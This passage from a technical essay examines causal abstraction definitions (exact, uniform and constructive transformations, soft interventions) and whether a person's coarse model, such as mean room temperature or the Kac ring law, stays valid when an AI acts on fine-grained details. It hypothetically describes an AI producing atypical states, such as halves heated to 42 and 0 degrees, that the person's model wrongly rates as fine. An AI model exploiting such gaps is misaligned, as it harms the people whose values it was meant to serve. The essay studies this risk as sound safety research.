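A model that passes must allow W' to be either 0 or 1 when the heating is 21, so its equations must include something other than heating. The simplest repair adds a variable S' to the person's model and makes W' = 1 only if T' is in the range and S' = 0. With T' as the mean and S' = S, the two models agree in every context. But this is no longer the model the person had. Revising it required knowing whether people are comfortable in uneven rooms, and here the answer came from the AI's variable W.

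The result is worse if τ may also reinterpret comfort. Let T' be the mean, and let W' be 1 whenever the mean is between 18 and 24 degrees. All of the person's equations now hold in every context, with τ_U ignoring S. The original model is therefore a uniform transformation of the AI's, and the AI values a room whose halves are at 42 and 0 degrees as if it were comfortable. This map led the AI to turn off the fan in the previous section. If we asked only for agreement under every distribution, we would accept it and reject the better map, which uses the farther half and would have kept the fan on.

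This happens because the interventions fix the meaning of some variables and not others. People set the heating, so a τ that mapped it wrongly would soon disagree with ω. But nobody sets comfort directly, so we can choose a τ that redefines it to make the equations hold. Requiring a τ-abstraction doesn't help, because τ can map low-level states that no context or allowed intervention produces to the remaining high-level states.

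Beckers and Halpern's strictest notion, constructive abstraction, does help. It builds each high-level variable from a separate group of low-level variables and allows every high-level intervention. If we group the variables in the natural way, T' comes from T1 and T2, and W' comes from W alone. Since τ must reach both values of W', W' must be either a copy of W or its reverse. The reverse fails in ordinary rooms, and we have already seen that a copy fails in uneven ones. No map passes, so we can correctly conclude that the person's model doesn't cover uneven rooms.

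That warning depends on the AI's model having a separate variable for comfort. The condition on groups can also exclude good maps. Wentworth sketches a low-level model whose variables are shuffled, with their order as another variable. τ has to use the order to find any original variable, so the groups overlap. The groups might overlap for the same reason in an AI's model that doesn't keep each person's data in a fixed place.

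### A distribution the person doesn't hold

A uniform transformation requires each low-level distribution over contexts to be consistent with at least one high-level distribution, which may give all its probability to a context that the person considers impossible. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (2025) overstates this requirement when it describes uniform transformations as requiring consistency "across all possible pairs of environments", where an environment is a distribution over contexts.

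Suppose the person's model has always had a background variable N for bad luck. They expect to be comfortable if the temperature is between 18 and 24 degrees and N = 0. As far as they know, N = 1 has never happened, and they give it probability 0. Formally, this is the repaired model with S' renamed, so it is a uniform transformation of the AI's model. Yet if the AI turns off the fan at a heating of 21, the person will still expect to be comfortable. The definition is satisfied because the distribution in which bad luck is certain fits the uneven room. The person doesn't hold that distribution and has no reason to connect N with the air in the room.

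A noise variable with enough possible values can remove any misfit of this kind. Suppose people can set the heating to ten levels and do nothing else to the room. Comfort at each level is a yes or a no, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible tables of comfort across the ten levels. If the noise variable in the person's model ranges over all these tables, the model can reproduce any pattern of comfort. It would pass whatever W was, so passing would be no evidence that the model is good.

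Noise in the simpler model can make up for a mismatch only if there are few interventions. Suppose N = 1 reverses the person's prediction about comfort and N = 0 leaves it unchanged. If 21 is the only permitted heating level, N = 1 gives the right answer for an uneven room. If 5 is also permitted, neither value works, because an uneven room is uncomfortable at both levels, but the model wrongly gives comfort at 5 when N = 1 and at 21 when N = 0.

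This kind of noise occurs in real constructions. Xia and Bareinboim's algorithm for building a high-level model from a low-level one begins by copying all the low-level background variables. In their drug example, the high-level model keeps only treatment and recovery and drops the variable for wealth. But the equation for recovery still includes the background variable behind wealth, and the drug still works only if that variable is 1. The high-level model can match the low-level one so well because it keeps all the low-level noise.

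They also assume that the high-level distribution Pr_H is the pushforward of Pr_L along τ_U, which Beckers and Halpern's definition doesn't require. This assumption removes the freedom to choose Pr_H, but it also means that the person's beliefs about the context must follow the AI's. If the AI knows that the air has stopped mixing, the person has to know it too, even if only as bad luck.

Requiring a τ-abstraction limits the noise, because every high-level context must correspond to some low-level one. S has only two values, so at most two of the 1,024 tables can have a counterpart. Once we remove the others, the noise variable is just S' relabeled. This is an improvement, because each value of the noise now stands for something in the AI's model that we could ask about.

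Noise also cannot absorb some misfits. If two low-level interventions have the same translation, the right side of the matching condition is the same for both, so their translated outcomes must be the same in every context. Suppose people can set the temperature of each half separately, and we translate these interventions using the mean. Setting the halves to 21 and 21 becomes "set T' to 21", and so does setting them to 42 and 0. In the same context, the first gives W = 1 and the second gives W = 0, but no value of any noise variable can make W' both 1 and 0.

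Total cholesterol fails for this reason when people can set LDL and HDL directly. Xia and Bareinboim point out that LDL minus HDL succeeds in their simplified model. Two people with a difference of zero may have high or low levels of both, but the effect on the heart is the same, so the difference meets the abstract invariance condition. Whether uniformity detects a coarse variable that violates this condition depends on which interventions are on the list, and therefore on whether an AI's action counts as an intervention.

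### When one distribution is enough

For finite models, the difference between agreement under one distribution and agreement under all distributions is smaller than it looks. The following result is new here, but it follows quickly from Beckers and Halpern's theorem.

Let i₁, ..., iₙ be the allowed interventions. In a low-level context u, they would lead to the list of translated outcomes

A(u) = (τ(M_L(u, i₁)), ..., τ(M_L(u, iₙ))).

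A high-level context w gives a similar list, B(w), with M_H(w, ω(i₁)) as its first entry and so on. An exact transformation requires only that each entry, taken separately, have the same distribution in both models. If the whole lists have the same distribution under Pr_L and Pr_H, and Pr_L gives every context a positive probability, then M_H is a uniform transformation of M_L.

To prove this, take any low-level context u. Its list A(u) has positive probability under Pr_L, so it also has positive probability under Pr_H. At least one high-level context w must therefore have B(w) = A(u). Setting τ_U(u) = w for each u gives a function that satisfies the matching condition, so by the theorem M_H is a uniform transformation. Conversely, if M_H is a uniform transformation, pushing any Pr_L forward along τ_U gives a Pr_H under which the whole lists match.

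So a single distribution is enough if it includes every context and we compare all the interventions jointly. Both conditions are necessary.

| | Compare each intervention separately | Compare all interventions jointly |
|---|---|---|
| Some contexts have probability 0 | The person's model of the room passes, because S = 1 has probability 0 | The same model still passes |
| Every context has positive probability | The model in which a light switch has no effect passes, because the other switch is a fair coin | Only uniform transformations pass |

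The result tolerates a small error. Let δ be the probability of the rarest context. If the two distributions over lists differ by less than δ on every list, then A(u) still has positive probability in the high-level model for every u, and the proof works as before. In practice this tolerance is tiny. If the rarest uneven context has a probability of one in a billion, a match accurate to one in a million may reveal nothing about it.

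This result also shows where uniformity belongs in the causal hierarchy of observations, interventions and counterfactuals. Comparing the interventions jointly rather than separately moves from the second level to the third, because one list then contains what would happen in the same context at a heating of 21 and at a heating of 5.

Xia and Bareinboim prove a related result about the third level. A high-level model matches a low-level one on all the counterfactuals that τ can translate if and only if we can replace each with a model that has the same counterfactual probabilities, so that the new high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the new low-level one. They note that constructive abstraction itself is a stronger condition than the match. One reason is that contexts with probability 0 don't affect counterfactual probabilities. If S = 1 has probability 0, the person's model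 of the room gets every counterfactual about the heating right and still fails uniformity when τ copies comfort.

*Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) describes the three levels together as containing all the causal information that a structural causal model entails. However, they leave out what the AI's equations imply would happen in contexts to which its model assigns no probability. This matters for value transfer because the AI's actions may bring about those contexts.

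Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, restate many definitions of abstraction in the language of category theory. They place constructive abstraction at the second level of the hierarchy and define a separate "counterfactual abstraction" at the third. Their treatment of background variables explains the apparent conflict with putting uniformity at the third level. Their models can have inputs. Their version of an exact transformation includes a map from low-level inputs to high-level ones, and the two models must match for every input. When they redescribe the election with 99 voters, for instance, the background variables are inputs.

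If the context is an input and the equations are deterministic, every outcome is certain once we know the input. The joint distribution of the outcomes then puts all its probability on the list A(u), so matching the entries separately in each context is the same as matching them jointly. The second and third levels differ only when we average over contexts. When the background variables are inputs, Lorenz and Tull's exact transformation is in this sense closer to Beckers and Halpern's uniform transformation than to the original definition.

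A joint comparison is harder to carry out than a separate one. We can't heat a room to both 21 and 5 degrees at the same moment, so experiments on the world don't produce whole lists. With access to the AI's model, we could run it repeatedly in one context and change only the intervention. The high-level lists would have to come from the person's model, including its predictions for contexts the person has never considered.

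*Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) proposes deriving the high-level counterfactuals from the low-level ones instead, by inverting τ. This also requires a probability for each low-level intervention that could carry out a given high-level one, such as each way of making the mean temperature 21. According to the paper, Judea Pearl examined a simpler version of this problem with a single model and concluded that any precise values for these probabilities rest on ad hoc, metaphysical assumptions. A uniform transformation doesn't need the probabilities, because all the low-level interventions with the same translation must have the same translated outcome. Without uniformity, the person's expected comfort at a mean of 21 degrees depends on how likely we think someone is to produce that mean with temperatures of 42 and 0.

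## Whether an AI's action is a context or an intervention

"Agreement under every distribution" covers every distribution over contexts, but not every intervention. The modeller chooses which interventions are allowed, and an AI may be able to carry out many others. Because modellers usually represent actions as interventions, two models can agree under every distribution and still disagree about something the AI can do.

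### Actions that nothing else in the model causes

In the simplest case, an action variable A has the equation A = U_A, and U_A appears in no other equation. Take any context u, and let u[a] be the same context with U_A changed to a. Then

M_L(u, A ← a) = M_L(u[a]).

On the left, the intervention replaces A's equation with the constant a, while on the right the equation is still there and gives a. Every other equation is the same on both sides and receives the same inputs, so the two states are equal.

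The advertisements in Beckers and Halpern's election example work like this, because each has its own exogenous variable that decides whether it airs. The heating H and the mixing S in the heated room work the same way. If the AI turns off the fan, each half of the room ends up at the same temperature whether we record the action as S ← 1 or as U_S = 1. Uniformity therefore covers this action even if S ← 1 isn't on the list, since some distributions make U_S = 1 certain. An exact transformation under the familiar distribution covers it only if S ← 1 is on the list.

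If every allowed intervention sets both H and S, each one has the same outcome in every context. The distribution of outcomes then doesn't depend on Pr_L, so a Pr_H that matches one Pr_L matches them all. Every exact transformation is therefore also uniform.

Recording an action only as a context gives a weaker test than listing it as an intervention, even though the resulting states are the same. In the earlier example of the staircase lamp with two switches, the person thinks that the bottom switch has no effect. If the list of interventions contains only "do nothing", this person's model is a uniform transformation of the AI's, because for every low-level context, τ_U can pick a high-level context in which the switch and the lamp happen to have the right values. Once we add "switch up" and "switch down" to the list, the lamp must be on after one and off after the other in the same context.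 The model then correctly fails the test, because the person's equation for the lamp doesn't contain the switch.

Most of an AI's actions also depend on other variables. Suppose the AI runs the fan exactly when somebody is in the room. No context then has a person in the room with the fan off, so uniformity doesn't cover that state unless "fan off" is on the list of allowed interventions. We can cover it by adding an exogenous variable that can force the fan on or off but normally has no effect. Any intervention can be turned into a context this way, but the modeller then has to decide which overrides to include, and that is much the same decision as choosing the list.

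### One instruction, several ways to carry it out

An AI can also act on variables in the middle of the system. For example, suppose the air in a simpler room always mixes, so T1 = T2 = H in every context and there is no S. The AI has a separate heater and cooler for each half and can set T1 and T2 directly. T' is the mean of T1 and T2, and τ copies comfort from W.

Setting the halves to 21 and 21 and setting them to 42 and 0 both translate as "set the mean to 21". A uniform transformation can't allow both interventions, and neither can an exact one, because after "set the mean to 21" the person's model would have to give comfort a probability of 1 to match the first and 0 to match the second. This is true whatever the distribution over contexts.

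| How the AI's model records halves at 42 and 0 | Exact transformation, familiar distribution | Uniform transformation |
|---|---|---|
| An allowed intervention | Fails | Fails |
| An override in a context of probability 0 | No constraint | Passes if the person's model allows for bad luck at 21 degrees |
| Not recorded | No constraint | No constraint |

The two requirements differ on whether two interventions can share a translation only when the interventions have different effects within contexts but the same overall distribution of effects. For example, two drugs might each cure half of all patients, but not the same half. An exact transformation can translate both as "give a drug", but a uniform transformation cannot.

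Beckers and Halpern also define strong abstraction, in which the modeller doesn't choose the list of allowed interventions. It allows every low-level intervention that has a translation under τ, including the one that sets the halves to 42 and 0. But they consider this too strong a requirement for some applications, and they make some abstractions valid by shortening the list. One of their examples amounts to two rooms, each with its own lamp, and a floodlight that lights both. The high-level model has one variable for whether each room is lit. Turning off the floodlight leaves every combination of lit and dark rooms possible, so it translates as "do nothing", even though it may darken both rooms. They fix this by allowing only interventions that hold the floodlight off. An engineer can agree to leave the floodlight alone, but removing an action from the list doesn't stop an AI from taking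 it.

Total cholesterol is the standard real example of an ambiguous manipulation, a problem the philosophers Peter Spirtes and Richard Scheines wrote about in 2004. If a patient has an LDL of 150 and an HDL of 50, we can bring the total down to 170 by lowering LDL to 120 or by lowering HDL to 20, but only the first helps the heart. Lowering the total to 170 therefore has no definite effect on the heart unless we specify how to do it.

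Zhu, Budhathoki and colleagues (2024), in *Meaningful Causal Aggregation and Paradoxical Confounding*, show that the ambiguity affects more than the size of an effect. Two identical shops each sell two products, and the sales of the products vary independently. Let the prices be $10 and $2 and let the sales be equally variable. Both owners want to know how total sales affect revenue:

- Owner A sets the total and draws the mix of products from the mixes that usually occur at that total. Each extra sale brings in $6 on average.
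- Owner B lets the expensive product sell as usual, and advertises the cheap one more or less until the total is right. Each extra sale brings in $2.

The shops' past records have the same statistics, with revenue rising by $6 per sale. Owner A concludes that this correlation is the causal effect. Owner B concludes that it is confounded, meaning that it differs from the causal effect. A hidden factor that drove both sales and revenue would create such a difference, but the detailed model has no hidden factor.

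Even the direction of causation can depend on how one intervenes. *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) considers two pairs of variables, with X1 causing Y1 but Y2 causing X2. These could be income and health in two regions, where income improves health in the first and health improves income in the second. Raising average income then improves average health if the money goes to the first region, but not if it goes to the second. The paper suggests that everyday causal talk is often about averages like these, for which it is hard to find even a weak consistency condition that is valid.

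Sometimes a better coarse variable removes the problem. If the shop owners weighted each sale by its price, any way of raising the weighted total by $100 would raise revenue by $100. *Structural causal models for macro-variables in time-series* (2018) proves a similar result for averages over time. With suitably matched averages of a cause and its effect, only the average value of the cause matters. But to choose such a variable, we need to know which effects we care about and how the details produce them.

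### The usual ways and the AI's way

Another response is to interpret an instruction by how people normally carry it out. Zhu and colleagues call owner A's method the natural micro-realization. It sets a total by drawing the details from their usual distribution given that total. They prove that the coarse correlation then equals the coarse causal effect if nothing confounds the detailed cause and effect.

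This rule has some appeal for an AI. An AI that set the mean temperature to 21 in the natural way would always produce an evenly heated room, and the person's predictions would be correct. But it would have to give up any method better than the usual ones, and the rule is undefined for a total that has never occurred, because there is no usual way to produce it. The assumption about confounding also matters. *Lost in Aggregation* (2026), which concerns treatments made up of several components, warns against mistaking a sampling technique for an intervention. The earlier example, in which wealthier patients took the drug more often, shows the difference.

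In *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019) propose a measure of abstraction error that accounts for how interventions are usually carried out. Their first measure for probabilistic models instead uses the error under the worst allowed low-level intervention. They note that this may be too strict, since a person who sets a room to 70°F doesn't normally consider superheating one corner and freezing the rest. We may also know that the heater has a fan, which makes even temperatures much more likely.

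So they introduce an intervention distribution, Pr_I(i | j), the probability that somebody who carries out the high-level intervention j does so by means of the low-level intervention i. It must be positive for exactly those allowed interventions that translate as j. The error for j is then

Σ_u Pr_L(u) Σ_i Pr_I(i | j) · d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), j)),

where d measures the distance between two high-level states. The overall error is the largest of these over all j, using the best τ_U that turns Pr_L into Pr_H.

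Suppose that when people set a room's mean temperature to 21°C, they heat it evenly except one time in a thousand, when one half is at 42°C and the other at 0°C. If a wrong prediction about comfort counts as a distance of 1, the error is 0.001. An AI that finds uneven heating cheaper may use it every time, which would raise the error to 1.

How bad this can get follows from a short calculation, which is new here. Let e be the error under the usual ways, and suppose the AI chooses the method i with probability q(i) instead of Pr_I(i | j). Its expected error is at most

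e · max_i [q(i) / Pr_I(i | j)].

In the example this is 0.001 × 1,000 = 1, so the bound is tight. To keep the error below 0.05 for any method the AI might choose, we would need e below 0.05 times the probability of the rarest method. The bound doesn't apply to methods that aren't on the list.

Zhu and colleagues have a more practical objection. They doubt that practitioners could agree on weights for all the ways of changing a coarse variable, which may summarise thousands of detailed ones. Value transfer adds a further problem, because the relevant weights would describe what the AI does, and the AI's methods change as it becomes more capable.

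An error in this measure doesn't always mean that the AI does harm. If τ copies comfort from W, the transferred utility of a room at 42 and 0 is low, so the AI avoids it even though the person's model predicts comfort. The dangerous τ computes comfort from the mean. The AI's outcome and the person's prediction then agree but are both wrong, and the error is zero for every method on the list, both on average and in the worst case.

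### Actions that change an equation

An AI that rebuilds the ventilation makes the kind of change that *Causal Abstraction with Soft Interventions* calls a "soft" intervention. Exact and uniform transformations cover only hard interventions, so they don't apply to it.

A hard intervention in the AI's model can be a soft one in the person's. Suppose the AI holds T1 at 30 degrees in the well-mixed room and leaves T2 = H. The mean is now (30 + H)/2, so the person's equation T' = H' becomes T' = 15 + H'/2. The person can understand this as a change in how the heating works. But when the heating is set to 12, one half of the room is at 30 degrees and the other is at 12. The mean is 21, so the person's model wrongly predicts comfort.

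Matching the models in every context isn't enough to translate soft interventions. Suppose at least one of two valves has always been open, and the AI rewires a warning light that depends on them. The rules "the light is on when both valves are in the same position" and "the light is on when both valves are open" agree in every context, but they disagree if the AI closes both valves. The paper proves that there is no unique translation in cases like this.

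The paper's solution is to require agreement in every state x as well as in every context u:

τ(F^i(x, u)) = G^(ω(i))(τ(x), τ_U(u)).

Here F^i(x, u) is the result of applying each low-level equation once to x after the intervention i. G is defined the same way for the high-level model. The state x can be any setting of the endogenous variables, including one that no context produces. This condition implies the matching condition for uniform transformations, because a solution of the equations is a state that they leave unchanged.

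In the well-mixed room, this condition gives a result that the earlier conditions could not. Let H' = H and let T' be the mean temperature. Suppose two states differ only in their temperatures, with halves at 42 and 0 in one and both halves at 30 in the other. Both states are uncomfortable, so in the same context the AI's equations turn them into the same next state, and τ must give both the same next value of comfort. But the person's equation gives comfort for a mean of 21 and discomfort for a mean of 30, so no τ that uses the mean can satisfy the condition, however it translates comfort. If T' is instead the temperature of the half farther from 21 degrees, and τ copies comfort from W, every equation matches.

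So the condition rejects the mean and accepts the better map, even though the halves are equal in every context. This result depends on the AI's equation for comfort being right about uneven rooms, including ones that have never existed. The paper describes its condition as equivalent to τ-abstraction when all interventions are hard, but this room shows that the condition is stronger. If people can only set the heating, the mean with comfort copied from W gives a τ-abstraction but fails the condition.

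Lorenz and Tull describe a similar requirement, called mechanism-level abstraction. Each equation of the high-level model must correspond to its own piece of the low-level model, and the two must agree after translation. When this requirement is met and an AI changes one piece, the person's other equations remain reliable. After a change to the ventilation, for instance, the person would have to relearn how heating affects temperature but not how temperature affects comfort. Lorenz and Tull leave open how often typical abstractions meet this requirement.

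Soft interventions are also limited, because the new function must have the same kinds of inputs and outputs as the old equation and can't depend on any variable that the old equation didn't use. An AI could rebuild the vents to deliver half as much heat, but making them respond to the weather would count as a soft intervention only if the original equation already included the weather. A soft intervention also can't add a variable. If the AI releases a gas that isn't in either model, we need a new low-level model with a variable for the gas, and a new τ defined on that model's states. If people have never breathed the gas, we can't determine from the old model's states what that τ should be.

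## Cases from physics and economics where large-scale laws hold only for typical states

Many useful concepts, including some of the most successful in science, would fail a test that required agreement under every distribution. Temperature, pressure and inflation each summarise a huge number of details, and the laws about them hold for most arrangements of those details but not all. This is not a problem as long as the exceptions never occur, but an AI that can choose the arrangement may produce them on purpose.

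### The Kac ring

In the late 1950s the mathematician Mark Kac introduced a toy model in which we can calculate exactly how such a law fails. In a version with 1,000 sites, the sites form a circle, each site holds a white or black ball, and some of the edges between neighbouring sites are marked. *When Does a Boltzmannian Equilibrium Exist?* (2016) gives the rule of motion. At each step every ball moves to the next site in the same direction, and it changes colour if it crosses a marked edge. The marks don't move.

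Physicists use the ring to study why large systems seem to run in only one direction. For example, ink spreads through water and never gathers together again, although the laws governing the molecules work equally well backwards. *Boltzmann's Dilemma* (Gottwald and Oliver, 2009) uses the ring to introduce coarse-graining, the step from a simple, reversible description of the parts to a typically irreversible description of averages.

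Let D be the fraction of white balls minus the fraction of black ones, and start with every ball white, so that D = 1. Mark each edge independently with probability 0.1. At each step about a tenth of the white balls turn black and a tenth of the black balls turn white, which suggests the law

D(t) = 0.8^t · D(0).

The law therefore predicts that the ring will approach an equal mix of white and black balls. After 10 steps the law gives 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.107, which means roughly 554 white balls and 446 black ones.

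For the first 1,000 steps no ball crosses the same edge twice, so the average of D over all markings is exactly 0.8^t. The value of D for a particular marking usually differs a little from this average. Two balls that start k sites apart, with k below 10, cross some of the same edges in 10 steps, so their colours tend to agree. The covariance of their colours is 0.8^(2k) − 0.8²⁰. Summing these covariances over all pairs of balls gives D a standard deviation of about 0.065 after 10 steps, so about two thirds of markings leave D between 0.04 and 0.17.

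If we put 100 marks side by side in one block, most balls cross no marks in 10 steps, and most of those near the block cross 10, so both groups stay white. Only 10 balls, at the two ends of the block, cross an odd number of marks and turn black, so D = 0.98. If we instead mark every tenth edge, each ball crosses one mark, so all 1,000 balls turn black and D = −1. Both rings have 100 marks, and somebody who knew only that number would expect both to be grey.

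*Probabilistic Explanations and the Derivation of Macroscopic Laws* (2019) gives an example of a system that never settles into a steady state. If every other edge is marked and all the balls start white, they are all black after two steps and all white again after four.

Arrangements like these become rarer as the ring grows. *What is nonequilibrium?* (2026) restates the ring's law as a law of large numbers, in which the total probability of the configurations that violate it tends to zero. With a million sites, the standard deviation of D falls from 0.065 to 0.002. *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026) concludes that typical behaviour and large numbers are enough for statistical mechanics to work, without ergodicity (roughly, the property that a system left alone would eventually pass through all the states available to it).

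The law also holds only for a limited time, however the marks are chosen. After 1,000 steps every ball has crossed every mark once, so all the balls have changed colour the same number of times. The ring is all white or all black, while the law predicts a D of about 10⁻⁹⁷. After 2,000 steps every ball is back to its original colour. *A rigourous demonstration of the validity of Boltzmann's scenario* (2017) notes that the ring repeats after twice as many steps as it has sites, so the time for which the law holds can grow only as a power of the ring's size. In this model, the grey state therefore can't last for an exponentially long time, as *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* says it does. For real gases, according to *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024), Boltzmann's account survives the objection from recurrence because a gas settles down quickly and takes vastly longer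 to return to its starting point.

### What uniformity would require of the ring

We can compare the two requirements by treating the marks as the context. The low-level model contains each ball's colour at the start and after 10 steps. The person's model contains only the two colour differences, D0 and D10, with the equation D10 = 0.107 · D0. The map τ computes these differences by counting the balls of each colour.

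This model is not a uniform transformation, because it gives one value of D10 for an all-white start, while the true value depends on the marking. A noise variable in the person's model could account for the difference if an all-white start were the only allowed intervention, but not if we may choose the starting colour of every ball, because two starts with 500 white balls in different places both translate as "set D0 to 0", yet the same marking can lead them to different values of D10.

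Uniformity would force the person's model to keep track of every ball. Suppose two starts gave the same D10 under every marking, including no marks, one mark anywhere, and two marks on any neighbouring edges. The single-mark cases imply that the differences between the two starts repeat every 10 sites, and the neighbouring-pair cases imply that differences 10 sites apart cancel. Both can be true only if the two starts are identical. Any coarser description of the start therefore fails under some marking.

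Agreement under one distribution is much easier to achieve. If we mark the edges independently of the balls, the average D10 is 0.107 · D0 wherever we put the white balls at the start. But the person's model needs some noise to match the full distribution, and the right amount depends slightly on the starting arrangement, so a model with only D0 and D10 will usually be an approximation.

### Three ways to measure the error

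Beckers and colleagues think this is normal in science. Their running example is El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific. An earlier study had sorted detailed maps of wind and sea temperature into a few coarse categories, looking for wind categories with well-defined effects on temperature categories. One temperature category matched what climate scientists call El Niño. The coarse model was informative, but its predictions only approximated the detailed outcomes.

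Their first measure of abstraction error uses no probabilities. It is

min over τ_U of the max over u and i of d(τ(M_L(u, i)), M_H(τ_U(u), ω(i))),

which is the error in the worst context, under the worst allowed intervention, with the best pairing of contexts. If this number is 0, the person's model is a τ-abstraction. For probabilistic models they average the error over contexts and keep the maximum over interventions. They also define the probability that the error reaches some threshold β, for readers who care about serious mistakes and not small ones. They write out this third measure only for two models with the same variables, but say that it extends to abstraction in the same way.

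They don't discuss the Kac ring, so the values below are new to this report. The only allowed intervention is to start with every ball white, and the error is the distance between the true D10 and 0.107. The first two columns use a normal approximation for the expected error and the probability of a large error.

| | Independent marks, 1,000 sites | Independent marks, 1,000,000 sites | Every tenth edge certainly marked |
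|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case over all possible markings | 1.107 | 1.107 | 1.107 |
| Expected error | 0.052 | 0.0017 | 1.107 |
| Probability of an error of at least 0.2 | 0.002 | practically 0 | 1 |

The worst-case error is as large as it could be, because D can't go below −1. In the smaller ring, the markings that turn every ball black have a total probability of about 10⁻¹⁴⁰ if we mark edges at random, so they add almost nothing to the expected error. This makes the expected error a sensible measure for a physicist, but it is of little use once somebody has decided to mark every tenth edge. The worst-case error covers that choice, but it doesn't reflect that a million-site ring is more predictable than a small one.

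The expected error is also stricter than Beckers and colleagues claim. They state without proof, in Proposition 4.5, that it is 0 exactly when the translated outcomes have the same distribution in both models for every allowed intervention. Zero error does imply matching distributions, but the lamp with two switches shows that the converse is false. All its distributions match, but however we pair the contexts, the person's model predicts the lamp wrongly after "switch up" or after "switch down". If a wrong prediction counts as a distance of 1, the expected error is 1/2. Zero expected error is equivalent to passing the joint comparison of interventions described earlier in every context with positive probability.

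A further theorem from the same paper applies when each high-level variable comes from its own group of low-level variables, as D0 and D10 do. An approximate high-level model is then an exact abstraction of some altered low-level model, which has the same variables but different equations. For the ring, the altered model could describe a world in which an all-white start always leads to 446 black balls after 10 steps, wherever the marks are. (The prediction has to be rounded to 0.108, since 1,000 balls can't produce exactly 0.107.) The person's model is exact for that altered world rather than for the real one, where the AI acts.

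### Fluids and energy

Fluids raise the same difficulty with real molecules. In *Definitions of Causal Abstraction*, Wentworth describes the molecules in two equivalent ways. One lists the position and momentum of each particle, which requires checking every pair for collisions. The other lists the mass and momentum at each place, so that each place interacts only with its neighbours. The fluid model also has only local interactions. In the later comment mentioned above, Wentworth says that the fluid model isn't a τ-abstraction but gives no reason.

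One possible reason is that a large-scale model can treat states that behave differently as the same state. In a box of gas whose molecules all have the same speed, the molecules might move equally in all directions, or half might move left and half right. Both arrangements have the same density, average velocity and energy at every point, so a simple fluid model treats them as one state. But in the second arrangement the molecules push three times as hard on the left and right walls, and don't push on the other walls until collisions scatter them. If somebody can set up either arrangement, two interventions with the same translation have different effects, which a τ-abstraction can't allow.

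Fluid equations work because collisions usually scatter the molecules long before anyone measures the fluid. Beckers and colleagues make a similar point about the ideal gas law, which people often take to apply only to gases in equilibrium. We could build this restriction into the map τ by leaving it undefined for gases far from equilibrium, but then no value would be assigned to those states.

Some failures of uniformity are not about typical states. In Beckers and Halpern's energy example, setting an object's mass translates as "do nothing", so the energies must have the same distribution whatever mass we set. This happens only if the object is at rest at height zero with probability 1. The energy model therefore fails under nearly all distributions, whereas the ring's law almost passes under an ordinary one.

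### The Phillips curve

In one case from economics, the people being modelled respond to the intervention. The economist A. W. Phillips reported in 1958 that British wages between 1861 and 1957 had risen faster when unemployment was low. Other economists found a similar relation between unemployment and price inflation in the United States, and some took it to mean that a government could choose among combinations of unemployment and inflation. American data from the 1960s fitted this relation well, with unemployment falling from 6.7% in 1961 to 3.5% in 1969 while annual inflation rose from about 1% to 5.5%. But in 1975 unemployment averaged 8.5% and inflation was about 9%, a combination that the earlier relation ruled out.

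Milton Friedman and Edmund Phelps predicted in the late 1960s that the trade-off between inflation and unemployment would not last once people came to expect inflation. Robert Lucas (1976), in *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, turned this into a general objection to the economic models of the time. People base their decisions partly on what they expect the government to do, so an equation fitted to their behaviour under one policy tends to change under another and may be a poor guide to choosing between the two.

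A small example with invented numbers shows how. Suppose

inflation = expected inflation + 0.5 × (6 − unemployment),

with everything in percent. As long as people expect 2%, the data fit the line "inflation = 5 − 0.5 × unemployment", and an economist will predict that 4% unemployment costs 3% inflation. Now the government holds unemployment at 4%, and people start to expect whatever inflation they saw the year before. Inflation is 3% in the first year, 4% in the second and 12% in the tenth. Expected inflation plays the part that uneven air played in the heated room. The simple model omits it, and it stayed constant in all the data. The difference is that nobody has to set out to change it, because the policy changes it as a side effect.

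Later evidence for the critique is mixed. The 1970s are not a clean test, since the steep rise in oil prices in 1973 and 1974 would have raised both inflation and unemployment anyway. Neil Ericsson and John Irons (1995), in *The Lucas Critique in Practice*, searched the literature and found virtually no evidence that the critique applied to actual estimated models. Glenn Rudebusch (2005), in *Assessing the Lucas Critique in Monetary Policy Models*, asked why equations fitted to past data often passed tests of stability even though American monetary policy seemed to have changed over the decades. He showed that in plausible models where people look ahead, policy changes of the size that had occurred would shift the fitted equations only slightly.

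In *The Slope of the Phillips Curve*, Jonathon Hazell and colleagues (2022) compared American states using price data going back to 1978. They found that unemployment had only a small effect on inflation even in the early 1980s, and attributed most of the sharp fall in inflation then to changed expectations about long-run policy. On this account, the curve shifted while its slope stayed fairly stable, which fits Lucas's argument about expectations better than the stability tests might suggest.

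I think Rudebusch's result is the most useful of these for value transfer. It suggests that a relation can survive modest policy changes even if it would fail under larger ones. This is more reassuring about a central bank that adjusts its interest rate rule than about an AI whose policy differs from anything in the data.

### Typical states and deliberate arrangements

The argument for accepting typicality is strong in physics. *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* (2001) argues that Boltzmann's explanation of irreversible laws is basically correct and that the most famous criticisms of his later work have little merit. If we required agreement in every context, we would have to give up temperature and fluid flow as well as the ring's greyness. The exceptions are also hard to find by chance. If we tried a million random markings of the 1,000-site ring and kept the one with the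 most white balls after 10 steps, D would reach only about 0.4.

However, someone who can place the marks doesn't need luck. Marking every tenth edge takes little intelligence and produces an outcome that random search would never find.

The law can also fail when the marks are typical. Suppose an AI knows where the marks are in an ordinary ring, where 446 balls would change colour over 10 steps. The AI is allowed to choose which balls start black, as long as half of them do. The law predicts that D will stay near 0. But if the AI starts with those 446 balls and 54 others black, only the 54 will be black after 10 steps, so D = 0.89.

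Someone could even break the law without knowing where any of the marks are, by reversing the direction of motion. If an all-white ring runs for 10 steps and is then reversed, each ball crosses the same edges again and is white after 10 more steps. The law, applied to all 20 steps, predicts a D of about 0.01. Nobody can reverse the motion of 10²² molecules in a litre of gas, but heating one side of a room and cooling the other is easy. How far we can rely on typicality therefore depends on what the AI can control, which may change.

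We could require agreement over a limited set of distributions, rather than over one or all of them. If we mark edges independently with probability p, the average of D after t steps is (1 − 2p)^t times its starting value. A person's model with a variable for p would be approximately right for a large ring at every density of marks, including densities that nobody had tried. Doubling p from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the predicted D after 10 steps from 0.107 to 0.006. Requiring agreement over this set of distributions would keep the concept of greyness and cover some new contexts, though not the arranged ones.

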